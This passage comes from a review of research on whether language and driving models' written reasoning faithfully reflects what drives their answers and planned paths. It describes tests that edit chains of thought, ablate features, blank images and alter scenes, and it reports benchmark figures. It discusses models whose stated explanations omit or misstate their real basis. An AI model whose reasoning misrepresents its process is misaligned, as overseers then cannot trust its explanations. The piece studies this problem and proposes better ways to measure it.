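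Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers planted the flawed argument. Inconsistencies in the models' ordinary output were comparatively rare. The 49.7% figure therefore reflects how these models handle bad reasoning planted in their output, not the share of their everyday reasoning that is unfaithful.

Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks. Training seemed to matter more. In two model families, versions trained on worked examples scored 60% and 61%, while versions that then went through reinforcement learning scored 46% and 51%.

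### Edits with a known consequence

When a model's reasoning is free text, it is hard to say what answer should follow from an edit to it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, the model checks a student's chemistry answer against a rubric, and the grade is the sum of the points for the items it marks as true.

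In an invented example, a student explains why ice floats, and the model fills in the rubric and gives a grade. A teacher then changes one mark in the rubric and asks the model for the grade again.

| Rubric item | Points | Model's marks | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ice is less dense than water | 2 | True | True |
| Says that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice | 4 | True | False |
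| Says that the lattice takes up more space | 2 | True | True |
| Gives a substance that behaves differently | 1 | False | False |
| Grade that the rubric implies | | 8 | 4 |
| Grade that the model gives | | 8 | 8 |

The original rubric and grade agree perfectly, so a reader would assume that the model added up the points. But they disagree after the edit, so the model may have formed an overall impression that the answer deserved 8 and then filled in a rubric to match.

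Somov and colleagues measure the two situations separately. Write C(M) for the answer that the rule gives for the intermediate steps M:

- Self-consistency = the share of items where the model's answer equals C(M) before any edit
- Strong faithfulness = the share of items where this holds both before and after the edit

The ice example counts towards the first but not the second. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasoning that contains enough information for the answer and reasoning that the model needs in order to give it.

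Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four tasks. The gap between the two measures averaged roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks and was smaller on the fourth, which involves checking statements against tables. For three of the larger models, self-consistency comes first in each cell and strong faithfulness second:

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Statements about tables | Tracing code |
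|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.16 |

The gap is widest on the code task, where the model writes down the value of each variable as a short program runs and the researchers then alter one value. The largest model was consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but consistent both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It could evidently work out the result from the program itself.

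Somov and colleagues also replaced steps that the model had got wrong with correct ones, and most models followed these corrections less often than they followed corruptions. This is some evidence against the defence that models resist a false rubric or trace because it is false. If they did, they should have followed corrections more often than corruptions. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the corrections all come from items that the model had got wrong, which are probably harder.

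Telling the model that someone may have edited the steps, and that the steps take priority, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Giving it a tool worked far better. The model only had to pass the steps to a program that applied the rule, and in most cases the gap fell below 0.03. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. That may be true for adding up rubric points, but the tool also keeps the model from answering from the original question. On the code task, they attribute the gap to models bypassing the trace. The tool usefully makes the system follow the steps, but it doesn't show that the model was following them before.

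### Edits inside the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, left the text alone and edited the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many separate features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question directly, and the autoencoder lists the features active at the point where it gives the answer.
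2. The model answers again after a chain of thought, and the autoencoder makes a second list.
3. The researchers remove the features on both lists from the internal state behind the direct answer.
4. They measure Δp, the fall in the probability of that answer.

A large Δp means the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. In tests of five small models on four sets of questions, removing these shared features had a substantial effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none.

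The overlap between the two lists barely predicted the size of the effect. Among items with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement between two internal states is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention, as is agreement between a rubric and a grade.

Wang and colleagues treat Δp as a measure of faithfulness, which is questionable. In the model that reacts to the word "empty", a feature for that word could be active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after writing about sticks and hands. Removing the feature would then sharply lower the probability of "contradiction", and the model would get a high score for a chain of thought that omits its real reason. Wang and colleagues report that some important shared features did not appear in the chain of thought. Their test shows that the two answers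 have a common basis, but not whether the chain of thought describes it.

### How faithful reasoning can fail

A chain of thought can be accurate even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Both imagined models would probably still answer "contradiction" after a truncation, one because of the word "empty" and the other because it can work out the point about the stick without writing it down. Both would fail the test, even though the second model's written reasoning was accurate. Similarly, if two steps in a chain are each enough to reach the answer, deleting either one won't change it.

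The difference between unneeded and false reasoning matters most on easy questions. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any written reasoning, so its low score on those questions shows that it didn't need the text. The score doesn't show whether the text was false, and Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful.

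Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. A chain that stops in the middle of an argument, or a page of dots, can change the answer just because it is unusual. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly on some tasks as the filler dots grew longer, and they suggest the unusual text as the reason. A test that counts any change of answer as a sign of faithfulness would wrongly include changes like these.

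*RFEval* can penalize a model for correctly rejecting a planted error. A model that names the flaw keeps its stance consistent, but if it then returns to its original reasoning and answer, its stance in both is unchanged. By the formula, the planted argument had no causal influence, so the item fails, even though this is surely the best response to a bad argument. Such cases can explain only a minority of the failures, since most were inconsistencies, but a model that was stricter about rejecting bad arguments would lose points for them.

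These tests also require the tester to write into the model's reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models often prevent. Han and colleagues tried to get around this by putting the planted argument in a message, but the models often treated it as something the user had said. The tests are therefore hardest for outsiders to run on some of the most widely used systems.

### The self-consistency objection

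Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that tests that edit the input or the reasoning measure only a model's outputs, not its internal process, and so can show only whether those outputs are consistent with one another. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal routes and still keep them consistent, perhaps because it learned both from people who were consistent.

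Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They are clearly right that it isn't sufficient, but less clearly right that it is necessary, because they also say that a model could give contradictory answers while using the same internal parameters. If so, an inconsistency doesn't prove that the explanation and the answer came from different processes.

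They acknowledge that the objection also applies to their own alternative, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This gets closer to the model's workings than comparing outputs does, but a model could still rely on the same input words for different reasons.

The objection seems to go too far, because an edit that changes an answer reveals something about the process that produced it. For example, an edit can distinguish the two models in the stick example. But it can't identify a single internal process, since many processes would respond in the same way.

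### Do the tests agree?

If the tests all measured one underlying property, they should give similar verdicts on the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 open models. The table gives the percentage of 100 e-SNLI items that each test judged faithful, for three of the models:

| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words in the input | 65 | 52 | 58 |
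| Planted hint in the input | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Truncated reasoning | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistake in the reasoning | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Filler text | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Paraphrased reasoning | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The same model scores anywhere from 1% to 65% across these tests because the scores largely reflect how easily an edit changes its answer. GPT-2, a weak early model, had close to chance accuracy, and edits to the hint or the reasoning hardly changed its answers. It therefore scored 0% on tests where a faithful model should change its answer and 100% on tests where a change counts against it.

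Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable, because a model can disclose an influence without using its written reasoning, or the reverse. A hint test measures the disclosure, and a truncation test measures whether the model uses its reasoning.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one test, then ran the others, and found a looser connection. Among the four edits to the reasoning, an improvement on one carried over to another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. But training a model to respond to inserted mistakes worsened its paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, presumably because the mistake test rewards sensitivity to changes in the text, while the paraphrase test rewards stability.

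The choice of test also has practical effects. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness measures to pick explanations for prompts, and found that the choice of measure could substantially change which ones were picked.

### Grading the tests

Even if the tests agreed perfectly, they could be wrong in the same way. A better check is to run them on a model when the researcher already knows the reason for its answers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to build such models by changing which claims a model treats as true.

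One of their questions is whether Rihanna is a singer. They make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test, run on the first copy, should score it above the explanation that she is a lawyer:

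- Diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score / all pairs

Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for tests of written reasoning, with the model Qwen2.5-7B first in each cell and Gemma-2-9B second:

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
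| Filler text | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Most of the figures are close to chance, and no test did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. On fact-checking, filler text was the best test for one model and the worst for the other. Results did not improve consistently with larger versions of Qwen (32 and 72 billion parameters).

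The inserted-word test from the previous section scored 0.000 throughout, probably as an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring. A pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the reasoning edits as pass or fail, filler text scored 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen. It reached 0.82 only when they measured the change in the probability of the answer.

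The known reasons are not entirely certain either. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts in the prompt and used explanations that the tested model had not written. To check that the change had worked, they tested whether each altered model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one. The models nearly always did so on fact-checking but did so less than half the time on analogies, so the 0.94 in the analogies column means little. Weak editing can't explain all the results, because the scores for filler text still ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 on fact-checking, where the changes worked best.

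Other attempts to grade the tests also have limits. *FaithCoT-Bench* uses more than 1,000 expert-labeled chains of thought to assess eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning. Its two annotators agreed closely, but they could judge only the text, so a method gets no credit for catching a fluent chain that hides a shortcut. Sun describes a newer approach that uses tasks where the output reveals which intermediate computations the model must have carried out. Sun notes that this standard, too, applies only to particular tasks.

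These results are evidence against treating any single intervention score as a measure of faithfulness, but they do not make match scores a better choice. For the two copies of the Rihanna model, a match score compares each explanation with the same reference, so it ranks the two explanations in the same order for both copies. Unless the explanations tie, that order is right for one copy and wrong for the other, so the match score gets exactly 0.5 however good the reference is. Intervention tests sometimes do better, but anyone who relies on one needs evidence that it works for their model and task.

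A single edit with a known consequence is easier to interpret than an overall score. If a teacher corrects a rubric and the grade stays at 8, the teacher learns that changing the rubric does not control the grade, even without knowing why.

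## Driving: matched answers and altered scenes

A driving VLA outputs a path, so a tester who edits its reasoning can measure the effect in metres instead of only checking whether a label changed. Most driving benchmarks compare the model's text with a reference and, separately, its path with the one a human driver took. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out that high scores on both comparisons don't show that the path depends on the text.

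Suppose a car approaches a crossing and a pedestrian steps out. The model writes, "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing," and plans a path along which the car slows down. Both outputs look right, but the car may already have been braking, and the model may have only continued that motion. If so, it would have planned the same path with nobody on the crossing.

### Where driving references come from

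The reference for this scene would depend on the dataset. In BDD-X, from 2018, annotators watched videos and wrote what the car did and why, inferring the driver's reasons from what they saw. nuScenes-QA fills question templates from a scene graph, which is a structured record of the objects in a scene and how they relate. A question might be whether the pedestrian is moving, but the answers average one word, too short to give a reason. DriveLM combines real street scenes annotated by people with scenes from a simulator. Its graph links questions about what is visible to questions about what will happen and what the car should do.

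The test set in *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 500 questions about short driving clips. In-house annotators wrote the questions, and more than 20 people took part in answering them. Each question has two reference answers. When the answers disagreed, reviewers collected more answers and kept the majority view, but they preserved differences in wording. The training data relied more on language models. Driving operators left brief notes about events, such as a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and GPT-3.5 turned the notes into questions and answers.

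Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, used GPT-4.1 to write the reasoning for DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes. For each scene, they gave the model the images, a list of what was in the scene and the path the human driver went on to take. They prompted it to explain that path in a predictive tone, without ever mentioning the future it had been shown.

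This resembles e-SNLI, whose annotators also knew the right label before they explained it. If the driver in the crossing example had slowed down to look for a parking space, GPT-4.1 would still have seen a slowing car and a pedestrian, and would probably have given the pedestrian as the reason. People with driving experience reviewed about 5,000 samples and sent back only two. They checked the description of the scene, the logic and the fit with the driver's path, but they had no way to check the driver's actual reason. The references may well be good explanations of how one ought to drive, but they don't record why any driver, let alone a model, drove that way.

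### Lingo-Judge and DriveLMM-o1

Marcu and colleagues trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It reads the question q, the model's answer c and one reference answer, and never sees the video. With two references r₁ and r₂, the score is:

- S = max(F(q, c, r₁), F(q, c, r₂))

Here F is the probability output by Lingo-Judge. Taking the higher value means an answer needs to agree with only one of the two people.

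Annotators rated the answers of 17 models to check the score. The models' average Lingo-Judge scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.950 with their average human ratings, compared with 0.941 for GPT-4 as a judge and 0.835 for BLEU. Lingo-Judge took about 10 seconds to grade the test set, while GPT-4 took over 13 minutes.

BLEU failed in a familiar way here, scoring the best model that Marcu and colleagues trained above people who were right far more often. The people, who saw only one frame of each clip, got 81.8% from Lingo-Judge and a BLEU score of 10.64, while the model got 60.8% and 15.00.

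Marcu and colleagues tuned Lingo-Judge to answers in the annotators' style, and they warn that it can give high scores to long wrong answers. Fuyu, a model they had not trained on their data, averaged 17.7 out of 100 from human raters and 45.4 from Lingo-Judge. The correlation of 0.950 is therefore good evidence that the score can rank models that write like the annotators, but weaker evidence that it can rank models that don't.

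Marcu and colleagues trained a language model on the dataset without any images. It still scored 38.8%, using only the questions and the usual answers to them.

DriveLMM-o1, which Ishaq and colleagues released in 2025, grades reasoning step by step. A judge model scores several dimensions, including risk assessment, adherence to traffic rules and scene awareness. One dimension is called "Faithfulness-Step", but it is a match score that measures how well the model's steps agree with the reference steps.

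Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026), in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, used DriveLMM-o1 to evaluate a system that can call measuring tools and look up past driving experience. The system's reasoning score was 80.03, up from 51.77 for the model they started from, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 79.09%, up from 37.81%. The rise in accuracy makes it likely that the explanations also became more correct, but neither score measures how far the answers depended on the written steps.

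### Answers without an image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models by changing the images they were given. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 17 settings. One uses normal images, 15 use images degraded by problems such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and one uses black images, so that the model has only the text of the question. GPT-3.5 scored each answer against the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, with some credit for the quality of the explanation.

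Each cell gives the score with normal images first and with black images second:

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0 / 35.2 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 41.7 | 49.1 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 39.5 |
| DriveLM's own model | 16.9 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 27.8 |

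With black images, GPT-4o kept at least 95% of its score on every task and did slightly better on two of them. Xie and colleagues conclude that scores with and without images are close across tasks and models. That is fair for GPT-4o but too general, because Qwen2-VL 72B's score on prediction fell almost to zero, at 5.6, though that task has only 61 questions. The low score may mean that the model often declined to answer, which would have been the right response to a black image.

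The multiple-choice questions help explain the result. On perception, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with images and 59.5% without, while guessing would give about 33%. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, so a model can guess that a car in the middle of the front view is probably going straight ahead. On behaviour, GPT-4o got 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Its score with images was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so removing the images made little difference.

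Guessing is even easier on DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their scenes. In its behaviour questions, 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight", so a model that always gave that answer would look competent. This imbalance is a reason to distrust high behaviour scores on DriveLM, but it doesn't explain the scores above, because Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in DriveBench.

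Results with a black image also don't establish what a model did with a normal one. GPT-4o might have used the pedestrian in the scene when it was visible, and relied on general knowledge only when the image was black. Still, the test shows that the score is a poor sign of whether a model used the image, because an invented answer can get a similar mark to one based on the scene.

In one DriveBench example, a right answer may have had the wrong basis. Xie and colleagues added motion blur to a scene and asked how the car was behaving. GPT-4o answered that it was steering slightly left and driving fast. The judge gave this answer 100 out of 100 and praised its use of clues from the environment. Xie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o inferred "driving fast" from the blur they had added.

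They also found that DriveLM's own model, trained on DriveLM data, beat the others by a wide margin on ROUGE but trailed GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B on the GPT score. They attribute most of its gain from training to learning the answer template.

More recent open models have similar problems. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about driving. With images, the best reached 78.3% on questions about bad weather and 80.2% on questions about junctions. With a blank image, the models often still gave confident driving advice and cited general safety rules or details they could not have seen.

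Gangisetty and colleagues also edited clear scenes to add fog, rain or snow without changing anything else. Depending on the model, between 13% and 39% of the answers changed. It is hard to say how many should have changed, since fog affects whether the driver needs headlights but not whether there is a junction ahead. The lowest figure still looks suspicious, because it belongs to Moondream 2B, which was right on 76.0% of the questions where the answer was "yes" but only 46.5% of those where it was "no". A model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the scene will change few of its answers.

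These are small models, well behind the strongest open ones, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems available. But developers often use models in this size range for driving, and the driving models in the next experiments are also around this size.

### Editing the reasoning and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, tested four driving VLAs that write about the scene before planning a path. Their method starts with the path that a model plans from its own unedited reasoning, written a_self. They then edit the reasoning, keep the camera images and everything else the same, and let the model plan again. For an edit T in scene s, the raw effect is the distance D between the two paths:

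- d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))

This distance could be large just because the model is sensitive to wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrase the reasoning in each scene and subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

- Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.9 m and rewording it moves the path by 0.3 m, Δ is 0.6 m. D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. Measuring the distance between the endpoints gave the same ordering of models and edits.

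For the crossing example, the five edits might look like this:

| Edit | What the model reads before it plans again |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite of the decision: "Speed up because the pedestrian is leaving the crossing." |
| Negate | A denial from a fixed template: "The road ahead is clear, so there is no need to slow down." |
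| Swap | A decision from another scene: "Nudge left to pass the parked van." |

To compare models, Manalu and colleagues divided each effect by the change they got from blanking the model's cameras. The table gives the results as percentages of that change. The last column comes from a separate check on unedited outputs. It counts how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the model's reasoning had named:

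| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 59 of 121 |
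| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to changes in its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by an average of 15.65% of the camera effect, while the three edits that changed its meaning moved them by an average of 3.26%. These averages count AutoVLA twice, once for each dataset. Counting each model once gives about 14% and 3%, which supports the same conclusion.

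Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. Deleting its reasoning moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes to its meaning had a clear effect of 14% to 19%. The model seems able to drive without the text, but false text can still influence it, which a test that only deleted the reasoning would have missed.

Part of the contrast may come from how much text the edits replaced. In the Alpamayo models, the reasoning is a single sentence, and the edits to its meaning replaced all of it. AutoVLA writes a longer, structured chain of thought, and these edits changed only the part that justifies the action. In ORION, they changed the justification that follows the recommended action. The remaining text in AutoVLA and ORION could still have pointed to the original decision. Manalu and colleagues don't separate this possibility from real insensitivity to meaning, so the 3.26% is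 weaker evidence of insensitivity than it first appears.

The percentages need careful reading because blanking the cameras removes everything a model can see, while an edit changes one decision, so the two effects shouldn't be expected to be equal. For Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was 0.64 m averaged along the path and 2.09 m at its end, which is enough to matter on a road. A safe model also wouldn't always follow its text. If the reasoning describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. But if the model's decision comes from the cameras in such cases, its text explains at best part of why it acts.

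Some driving models can't pass such a test even in principle. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planner does not take the written reasoning as input. A benchmark could still grade that reasoning against a reference.

### Saying left and going left

The last column of the table seems to contradict the others. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, though changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed with the meaning of its text, but ended on the stated side in only 46% of cases.

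The text and the path can agree without the path depending on the text, because something else can cause both. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its camera images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using the text to plan the path. Editing the text then leaves the path mostly unchanged. The shared instruction probably explains much of the agreement, although Manalu and colleagues didn't vary the instruction to check.

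The car's path can depend on the text without agreeing with it. The distance measure records how far the path moved, but not whether it moved in the direction the new text described. A sentence about passing a van on the left could make the car slow down and stay in its lane, and this would still count as an effect. Some edits changed only the decision about speed, so they gave no left or right direction to check.

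The low agreement of the Alpamayo models may partly reflect the measure. Manalu and colleagues checked only whether the path ended to the left or the right, which works for turns. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended 7.06 m apart at the median, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the gap was only 0.01 m.

The examples of its reasoning suggest why, since they include small manoeuvres such as a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. A car that moves half a metre to the right, passes the truck and returns to its lane has carried out the manoeuvre the text described, but its path may end a centimetre to the left of where it began. The check would count that as a contradiction. When the start and end of the path are this close together sideways, the side it ends on is almost random, and 71 out of 155 is about what chance would give. A better measure would be the largest sideways movement along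 the path, relative to the lane.

Not every mismatch is due to the crude measure. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. When the researchers edited the truck out of the images, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its planned path stayed roughly the same.

That scene comes from their second experiment, an input-change test on three of the models. They removed the object that a model's reasoning had named, such as the truck, from every relevant frame, along with its shadow and reflections. Five people compared three removal tools, and the highest-rated tool averaged 4.61 out of 5 for realism and quality. The final set included 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

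After the edit, none of the models still cited the removed object. This is somewhat encouraging, since a model that only recited likely hazards might have kept mentioning the truck. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the failure could be common or rare.

Their experiment also lacks a control in which an irrelevant object is removed. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, included such a control by masking either the object that caused the accident or an unrelated one in accident videos. Their models changed decisions at similar rates in both cases, while people changed theirs only when the cause was masked. A changed decision alone is therefore weak evidence that a model recognized the cause.

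### What a planner can use instead of reasoning

DriveMind was built to find out what else might produce the path. Song and colleagues trained versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with different parts of the data missing. By "motion data" the table means the car's current speed and state, its recent positions and its route. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulator that carries out the plan. Both cover three seconds of driving:

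| What the model had in training and use | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model trained and run without images or written reasoning planned as well as the complete version, but scores fell sharply when the motion data was removed. A car mostly continues its current motion over three seconds, and these scores evidently reward predicting this. They would not show that a model had missed a pedestrian unless the pedestrian affected the driving within those three seconds.

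The comparison shows that reasoning was not needed to learn the task. It doesn't prove that the model trained to reason ignores its reasoning, because that model might have learned another route to the same score. Manalu and colleagues make this objection and say that the study did not intervene on the reasoning of a fixed model, but Song and colleagues do report one such test. They replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is good evidence that the reasoning had little influence on planning quality, though an average score can hide changes to individual paths.

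They also falsified the motion data. In one test they told the model that the car was drifting sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, which the images did not support. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the false drift would add up to 3 m over three seconds. To compare cars at different speeds, they divided the shift in the path's endpoint by the shift that the false drift implied:

- Relative effect = distance between the two endpoints / (δ × v × T)

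Here δ is the size of the drift as a fraction of the speed v, and T is the length of the plan in seconds. A model that ignored the false reading would score 0, and one that followed it exactly would score 1. The model scored 2.17, so it moved more than twice as far as the error implied.

In another test, they mirrored the car's recent positions, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned path switched sides too. In every sample they inspected by hand, the written reasoning still supported the original direction, which matched the images. The explanation would have received a full match score even though the planned path went the other way.

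This is stronger evidence than the ablations because it shows what determined the path and that the text did not mention it. But the evidence comes from models that Song and colleagues trained themselves, and the results for Alpamayo-1.5 suggest that the text has more influence in other designs.

### Questions about counterfactuals

Some benchmarks of counterfactual reasoning can sound like the same kind of test. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes. Some are counterfactual, such as whether a car that drove through a green light would still have done so if the light had been red. Others are about which objects influence the car now, which could soon do so, and which are irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal graph of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the graphs before a language model wrote questions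 from them.

A model that answers "no" to the question about the red light matches the reference and has learned something about traffic. To test whether the light affects its driving, someone would have to turn the light red in the images, run the model again and see whether it stops. A model could give the matching answer and still drive through the red light.

The best of the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench* answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Across models, this accuracy had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the car's real path (r = −0.1). This gives no evidence that one can judge a model's driving by its answers about causes, though with only 13 models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction.

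Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan paths under a stated change, and supplied 1,000 reference paths. This comes closer to an intervention, since the model has to act on the change. But the images still show the original scene. A model that relies on the images instead of a sentence saying the light is red will lose points, even though relying on the images may be safer. The reference paths are also constructed, because nobody can record what a driver would have done under the change.

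In their one reasoning-change test, on a single scene, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions left its path unchanged. Manalu and colleagues found clear average effects for the same model over 349 driving events. Both results can be right, since an average effect can come from some scenes while the path stays the same in others. The larger experiment deserves much more weight for a claim about the model in general.

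Oh and Lee trained models to write a counterfactual explanation of how an accident might have been avoided before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. The models became more cautious. When stopping was right, Qwen2.5-VL 3B chose it 45.7% of the time, up from 21.7%, but when keeping going was right, it chose that only 45.1% of the time, down from 59.3%. The written reasoning had apparently affected the decisions. But the models still reacted about as much to the removal of an irrelevant object as to the removal of a cause, so they seem to have become more inclined to brake in general rather than better at recognizing danger.

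### Making the stated facts count

A developer can also build the system so that certain statements affect the path in a known way. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, kept an existing planner fixed and had a separate model write a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A set of rules then rejected any candidate path that conflicted with one of the facts. If the sheet says the light is red, the planner cannot choose a path that crosses the stop line, unless every candidate conflicts with some fact. Whenever the rules change the path, an engineer can look up which fact caused the change.

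Jain and colleagues ask separately whether a fact is right, whether it changes the driving and whether the change helps. On a difficult test set, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points. The score was 3.5 points lower with facts from the wrong scene than with the right ones, so the content mattered. The check scored 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the same frames without consulting any facts, but this difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the gain over the corresponding control was 3.6 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

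The weak point was the accuracy of the facts, as the model that wrote them missed about a third of the red lights on real images. Comparing the sheet with a reference is the right way to find such errors, because here the rules guarantee how a stated fact will affect the path. The guarantee covers only the changes that the check makes. It doesn't explain why the planner proposed a path or why it selected one of the paths that passed.

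## Medicine: clinicians' reasoning as the standard

Doctors routinely write down why they reached a diagnosis, so benchmark builders have a lot of expert reasoning to use as references. These references are better sourced than most of those in language inference or driving, because many of the doctors examined the patient or read the scan themselves. But a doctor writing up a case for publication already knows the final diagnosis, much as the e-SNLI annotators knew the label. A model may also reach the same diagnosis through different reasoning.

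### Reasoning recall

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from 98,994 published case reports. They kept those containing the word "differential", since a differential diagnosis compares the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. A language model turned each report into a patient history, a numbered list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis. After more filtering, 14,489 cases remained, 897 of them set aside for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the reasons true to the report and clinically relevant in 93%.

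The tested model reads the history, reasons in writing and gives a diagnosis. Write Rᵢ for the clinicians' reasons in case i and Tᵢ for the reasons in the model's text. Then:

- Recall on case i = |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|
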